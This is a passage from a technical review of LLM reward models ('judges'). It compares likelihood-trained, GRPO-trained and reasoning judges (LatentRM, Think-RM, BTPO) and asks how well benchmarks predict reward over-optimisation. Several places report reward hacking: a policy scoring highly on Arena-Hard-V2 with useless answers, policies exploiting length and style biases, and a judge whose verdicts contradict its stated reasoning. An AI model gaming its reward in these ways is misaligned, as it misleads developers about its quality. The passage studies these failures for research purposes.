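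Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found the same decline with GRPO. They broke human annotators' explanations into separate points and measured how many of them a judge's reasons matched. Training on verdicts alone lowered the match from 25% to 21%. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Multiplying the verdict reward by a score for matching the annotators' points raised the match to 37%. A policy trained against the improved judge scored 69.1% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative-writing prompts, compared with 62.0% for one trained against the verdict-only judge.

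This suggests another explanation for the story experiment. The GRPO-trained judges may have learned shortcuts that work on stories written by people but fail on stories written by a policy. Raychev and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not test it. BTPO would not obviously prevent the problem, since it doesn't check the thoughts either.

Language models graded much of the evidence for better policies, so it calls for some caution. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the best policy gained 13 to 34 points over the starting model on three model-graded benchmarks. On five tests with checkable answers, covering mathematics, science, code and precise instructions, it scored 0.4 to 1.4 points below the starting model. The policy may have become better at conversation, which those five tests don't measure. But Liu and colleagues showed that a policy can score highly on Arena-Hard-V2,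 one of the three model-graded benchmarks, with useless answers.

### How well do benchmarks predict over-optimisation?

Developers usually choose a judge by its static accuracy on a public benchmark. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested how informative this accuracy is in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They gave each of 14 judges a number, γ, for how badly optimisation against it went wrong on mathematics problems. They then built 16 versions of a benchmark and measured how well a judge's score on each version predicted its γ.

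Versions built like RewardBench, which sets one good response against one bad one, explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in γ between judges. The best versions explained more than 80%. Three features made the difference:

- The good and bad responses differed in correctness and as little as possible in anything else, so a judge couldn't tell them apart by style.
- Each problem had several comparisons, for instance one right solution against nine wrong ones. A judge that guesses gets a single pair right half the time, but ranks the right solution above all nine only one time in ten.
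- The responses came from many different models. Rewriting one response in several styles added little variety and predicted much less.

The best measure of a judge depended on how the developer would use it. A strict score, which gives credit for a problem only if every right solution beats every wrong one, predicted best-of-n sampling results well and PPO results less well. Best-of-n sampling needs only the top answer to be right, while PPO learns from the whole range of scores.

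Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible. Once a benchmark explained more than about 90% of the variation in γ, its scores predicted the policies' performance less well. γ depends on the reinforcement-learning algorithm and its settings, so a benchmark tuned to γ may suit only one way of training.

They also tested their design outside mathematics, with nine judges and best-of-16 sampling. The design predicted results on code better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, judges with higher RM-Bench scores tended to select less appropriate behaviour, while the new design ranked the judges roughly in the right order.

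Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, predict best-of-n results well, but a high score is necessary, not sufficient, for good results in reinforcement learning. The paper advises developers to apply a high-scoring judge's training recipe in their own set-up instead of using the finished judge. This fits Razin and colleagues' result that a judge can suit one policy and not another.

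These findings limit what a developer can conclude from BTPO's accuracy figures. Feng and colleagues tested their judges on single pairs, the format that predicted over-optimisation worst in Kim and colleagues' experiments. A judge that scores several points higher on such a test could be more robust, less robust, or equally robust.

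## Does likelihood training of the judge reduce over-optimisation?

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, Peking University and Tencent, 2026) reports the closest published test of whether likelihood training of the judge protects a policy from over-optimisation. It presents LatentRM, a reasoning judge whose reasoning traces are trained by likelihood. Lee, Bai and colleagues compared LatentRM with three other judges built on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and trained a policy against each judge.

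### A written thought and a scalar judge

LatentRM has two parts, a generator and a scalar judge. The generator reads a prompt with all its candidate responses, writes a list of criteria, assesses each response, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The scalar judge starts as a copy of the generator with a layer that outputs numbers instead of text. It reads everything the generator read and wrote, then gives each response its own score. Only the scalar judge's scores are used, and training does not depend on whether the generator's scores are right.

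Some training prompts have up to eight ranked responses, so Lee and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. With two responses, it is the same as Bradley-Terry.

### A lower bound on the likelihood

Take a pair of responses, and let q(z) be the probability that the scalar judge sides with the label after reading thought z. The judge's overall q is the average of q(z) over the thoughts that the generator might write. Jensen's inequality then gives

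log q = log(average of q(z)) ≥ average of log q(z).

LatentRM maximises the bound on the right-hand side. Suppose two equally likely thoughts lead to q(z) = 0.9 and q(z) = 0.1. Then q is 0.5 and log q is −0.69, but the bound is −1.20, the same as for a judge that always gives 0.3. If both thoughts led to 0.5, the bound would equal log q. The bound therefore penalises a judge whose verdict depends on which thought it writes.

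The size of the gap follows from Bayes' rule. Let π(z) be the probability that the generator writes z, and π(z | label) the probability that it wrote z given that the verdict matched the label. Then q(z)/q = π(z | label)/π(z), and taking logs and averaging over π(z) gives

log q − average of log q(z) = KL(π(z), π(z | label)).

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the same gap for models that learn to reach a known answer. *RLP* (2025) studies thoughts that a model writes before predicting the next word, and proves that the gap disappears only when every thought leads to the same probability for that word.

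The bound is valid because q is a single average. In BTPO, q is a ratio of two averages, so Feng and colleagues estimate its gradient directly. Writing a separate thought about each response doesn't require this ratio, though. BTPO averages the "Yes" probabilities for each response and then compares the averages. It could instead compare the two probabilities for each pair of thoughts and then average the results. q would then be a single average, and the same bound would apply.

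### Where the bound puts its weight

The bound pushes the scalar judge by 1 − q(z) after each thought. This averages to 1 − q, so the bound keeps the misalignment weight, but it distributes that weight across thoughts differently from exact likelihood. With the thoughts that lead to 0.9 and 0.1, exact likelihood pushes equally hard after both (0.09 each), while the bound pushes nine times as hard after the misleading thought, the one that leads to 0.1 (0.45 against 0.05).

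The generator's reward for a thought is log q(z), minus the average reward of the eight thoughts in its group. Here too, the logarithm gives more weight to under-trained pairs. If q(z) is 0.02 for one thought and 0.04 for another, their rewards differ by 0.69. If the values are 0.96 and 0.98, the rewards differ by only 0.02. Rewarding q(z) itself would treat both cases alike, as the expected-accuracy objective does. As in BTPO, the graded reward still gives a signal when every thought leads to the wrong ranking.

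LatentRM accurately follows a bound that approximates the likelihood objective, while BTPO estimates the exact objective with some bias. In the earlier example, where one thought in ten leads to 0.9 and the others to 0.1, the exact likelihood pushes towards the good thought with strength 4.4∇ρ. With four thoughts, an estimate like BTPO's pushes with an average strength of 1.8∇ρ. The bound pushes with strength 2.2∇ρ, apart from a small constant factor, however many thoughts the judge samples. With few samples, the bound is therefore not much worse than the direct estimate.

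### Four judges on the same data

Lee and colleagues trained three baselines for comparison:

- The scalar judge reads one response at a time, writes nothing, and learns by likelihood.
- The generative judge uses the same prompt as LatentRM's generator, but its written scores are final. Its reward is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the written scores put every pair of responses in the right order and −1 when they reverse every pair.
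- The multitask judge has both of LatentRM's parts. Its scalar judge learns by likelihood, but its generator is rewarded for the τ of its written scores.

With two responses and no ties, τ is 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, so its average is 2q − 1, where q is the probability of a right verdict. Maximising this average is therefore equivalent to maximising expected accuracy. The team subtracted the group's mean reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the comparison is with the expected-accuracy objective rather than with GRPO's weights.

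The training data contained 43,201 prompts with ranked responses, covering general chat, mathematics, science and code, safety, and responses designed to fool judges. The table shows τ on held-out data from the same sources, and accuracy in per cent on two outside benchmarks, RM-Bench and the part of PPE with checkable answers. In RM-Bench's easy pairs the better response has the more attractive style, while in the hard pairs the worse one does.

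| Judge | τ, same sources | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Generative, before training | 0.497 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Generative | 0.588 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | 0.706 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

LatentRM had the best overall score on all three tests, beating the generative judge by 0.124 in τ, 1.5 points on RM-Bench and 8.1 on PPE. But the multitask judge, whose generator was rewarded for τ, achieved most of that gain on two of the tests (0.118 in τ and 7.9 points on PPE). The main improvement on those two tests therefore came from adding a scalar judge that reads the thoughts. This scalar judge learned by likelihood, but it also replaced written scores with unrestricted numbers, and the experiment doesn't separate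 the effects of the two changes. Training the thoughts by likelihood as well added 0.006 in τ, 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE.

The easy and hard pair columns are the most relevant to over-optimisation, because a policy can exploit a judge that rewards style. The scalar judge scored 25 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones, although its training loss applied the misalignment weight throughout. The generative judge dropped 10 points, and the two judges that combined thoughts with a scalar judge dropped about two. Among these judges, reading a written assessment was associated with much less style bias, while likelihood training alone left a large bias.

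LatentRM's scalar judge often reached the right ranking even when the generator's written scores were wrong, and it did so more often than the multitask judge's did. Lee and colleagues suggest that the generator's thoughts became more informative because training did not push it to write correct scores. As a result, the written scores can contradict the scores used to reward the policy, which could mislead a developer who reads the thoughts to check the judge.

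### A hundred steps of policy training

The team then trained a policy against each judge for 100 steps of GRPO, with a KL penalty and four answers per prompt. Each policy started from the same 4-billion-parameter model as the judges. The team drew 200 prompts from each of the five test sets. A larger model, Qwen3.7-plus, compared the LatentRM policy's answers with those of every other policy. The win rates correct for the evaluator's bias towards long answers. The intervals below assume 1,000 independent comparisons and account only for sampling error.

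| Opponent | How the opponent's judge learned | LatentRM policy's win rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | – | 56.9% | 54–60% |
| Scalar judge's policy | Likelihood | 58.5% | 55–62% |
| Multitask judge's policy | Rank correlation for thoughts, likelihood for scores | 52.0% | 49–55% |
| Generative judge's policy | Rank correlation | 51.5% | 48–55% |

LatentRM clearly improved the policy without making its answers longer. They averaged 1,289 tokens, the fewest of any trained policy. But the LatentRM policy's leads over the policies trained with the multitask and generative judges are within sampling error. The team trained each judge and policy only once, so the true uncertainty is larger than sampling error alone.

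The multitask comparison is the cleanest test of the objective, since the two judges have the same design and differ in how their thoughts are trained. The objective may not be the only other difference, though, because Lee and colleagues mention a small penalty for drifting from the starting model only for the baselines. Both scalar judges were also trained by likelihood, so the test doesn't compare likelihood with expected accuracy for the scores that the policy received. The generative judge was trained entirely on rank correlation, but its policy was about as good as LatentRM's despite the large gap in τ and PPE accuracy. Likelihood could still have a modest benefit, since both intervals reach 55%.

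Lee and colleagues write that the scalar judge's policy over-optimised, because it lost to LatentRM's policy more often than the untrained policy did. This evidence is indirect, and the difference of 1.6 points could easily be chance. They report neither the scalar judge's scores during training nor a direct comparison between its policy and the untrained one. If the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, the scalar judge's policy would beat the untrained one about 48% of the time, which suggests that 100 steps of training did not improve the policy. If the scalar judge's scores rose during those steps, as they normally would, this is over-optimisation in the sense that the policy's quality stalled while its scores rose.

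By the same calculation, the generative judge's policy would win about 55% of the time against the untrained policy and about 57% against the scalar judge's policy. The judge trained only by likelihood therefore produced the weakest policy, and the one trained only on correct rankings did about as well as the best. This shows that likelihood training isn't enough to make a judge useful for training a policy, let alone safe to optimise against. We can't conclude that likelihood training did harm, because the scalar judge also wrote no thoughts and saw only one response at a time.

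A hundred steps is also a short run for studying over-optimisation. In the creative-writing experiment of Raychev and colleagues, where judge and policy were also Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, the gold rating peaked at about step 320 under the reasoning judge. Liu and colleagues' policies took at least 700 steps to learn their most successful trick. The set-ups differ too much for exact comparison, but training of the LatentRM policies may have stopped well before any decline. The evaluation also covered only the final policies, so it measured their gains at that point but not how long those gains would last.

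### Safety data and the missing easy examples

LatentRM did worse on safety, with a τ of 0.850 on the safety test set, against 0.875 for the multitask judge and 0.929 for the plain scalar judge. Its policy also trailed the multitask judge's policy in win rate, both on safety prompts and on prompts designed to fool judges. Each set had 200 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

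Lee and colleagues suggest that LatentRM concentrated on general chat and mathematics, which made up 70% of the training data, at the expense of smaller categories. That would run against the purpose of the objective, which is meant to stop a judge from neglecting part of its data. But their explanation doesn't fit the results well. The science and code set and the set designed to fool judges were as small as the safety set, yet LatentRM slightly beat the multitask judge on both. Another possible explanation is the misalignment weight. The judges already fitted the safety pairs closely, so likelihood training would have given those pairs little weight, although it should have done the same to the well-fitted pairs in the set designed to fool judges.

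The choice of data also limits what the experiment can show about neglected pairs. Before training, the team discarded 40% of the 80,000 examples they had collected. They trained small networks to predict the rankings from simple measurements of the text, tested the networks on unseen data, and removed the examples predicted best. This was meant to keep the judge from learning superficial patterns. The method adapts a filter by Gao, Li and colleagues, but removes the easiest pairs instead of the hardest.

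Such a filter does before training part of what the misalignment weight does during training. In the earlier length example, 90 of 100 pairs favour the longer response, and a network given only simple measurements would predict those best. Removing 40 of them would leave 50 common pairs and 10 rare ones, so the rare pairs would have more influence under any objective. All the judges were trained on the filtered data, which may have helped the generative judge most, since its objective gives under-trained pairs no extra weight. Likelihood might have had a larger advantage on unfiltered data. The held-out examples also came from the filtered data, so the τ scores don't measure how well the judges would do on the easy examples.

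### Think-RM

A second experiment compares policies trained against judges that were themselves trained in different ways. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) built pairwise judges on Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. The first stage trained the judge to maximise the likelihood of long thoughts and correct verdicts from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The second used GRPO to reward correct verdicts. One version of the judge only picks the better response. The other also rates how much better it is, and gets half the reward if it picks the right response but misjudges the margin.

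The team at Georgia Tech and Amazon compared these judges with a scalar Bradley-Terry judge and with two generative judges trained using only the likelihood stage, on shorter explanations written by people or by QwQ-32B. They trained a policy against each judge on 3,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The table shows each policy's percentage win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its average answer length in tokens.

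| Judge used to train the policy | Judge's training | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate, raw | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.5 | 31.1 | 2,296 |
| Scalar | Likelihood | 27.5 | 33.1 | 2,300 |
| Generative, human explanations | Likelihood | 31.9 | 40.3 | 2,430 |
| Generative, QwQ-32B explanations | Likelihood | 31.7 | 41.1 | 2,408 |
| Think-RM, picks a winner | Likelihood, then GRPO | 31.6 | 47.2 | 2,838 |
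| Think-RM, rates the difference | Likelihood, then GRPO | 31.9 | 42.7 | 2,574 |

After the length correction, the four generative judges produced almost equally good policies, so by this measure Think-RM's long thoughts and GRPO stage together made almost no difference. The Think-RM version that picks a winner did score higher on RM-Bench, at 75.1%, while the comparable judges trained on shorter explanations scored just under 68%. It had already scored 75.2% before the GRPO stage, so GRPO didn't produce that lead. Hong, Yu and colleagues attribute the similar policies to similar judge accuracy on the kind of data used for policy training, 65.0% against 64.4%.

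The policy with the highest raw win rate wrote answers 24% longer than the untrained policy's, and correcting for length removed its whole lead over the others. GRPO may have made the judge favour length more, but the Think-RM judges also learned from much longer thoughts. In the version that picks a winner, the policy's reward for winning a comparison also shrank as the judge's thought grew longer, on the theory that long thoughts indicate a close contest.

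As in the LatentRM experiment, the scalar judge learned by likelihood and produced the weakest trained policy. It was also the only judge that scored answers one at a time, while the others compared them in pairs. The two generative judges trained only by likelihood also differed from the rest by voting over four verdicts. Hong, Yu and colleagues report only final results, so they don't show whether any of these policies had passed its peak.

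### Experiments that change only the judge's reward

Two teams (Lai and colleagues; Wang, Liu and colleagues) held the judge's design fixed, changed only its reward, and then trained a policy. Both compared a reward for correct verdicts with one that also required good reasons. Neither team included a judge trained by likelihood, and the stricter rewards relied on reference explanations, which gave the judge information that the labels don't contain.

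Lai and colleagues also trained policies with the untrained judges, which shows how much difference the verdict reward made. The table gives each policy's average score over eight benchmarks. Before training, the policy averaged 53.9.

| Judge | Before judge training | Rewarded for verdicts | Rewarded for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

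Training on verdicts raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained against it was no better. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, that policy's score fell from 67.6% to 58.3%, whereas the score of the policy trained against the untrained judge fell only to 64.8%. These results support the criticism that rewarding correct verdicts is a poor way to prepare a judge for policy training. They can't show that likelihood training would do better, because the problem may have been the lack of a check on the judge's reasons.

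Wang, Liu and colleagues found a smaller benefit on Arena-Hard-V2's technical prompts than on its creative ones. The policy scored 21.2% with the stricter reward and 19.1% with the verdict reward, and the two intervals overlap. When they rewarded the judge only for the quality of its reasoning, it gave verdicts that contradicted that reasoning.

No published experiment appears to compare policies trained against two judges that differ only in whether the judge was trained by likelihood or by expected accuracy or GRPO. The nearest controlled comparison among scalar judges is Zhu and colleagues' work on soft labels. Policies in that work over-optimised less when the worst-fitted pairs were given less weight, though many of those pairs were mislabelled.
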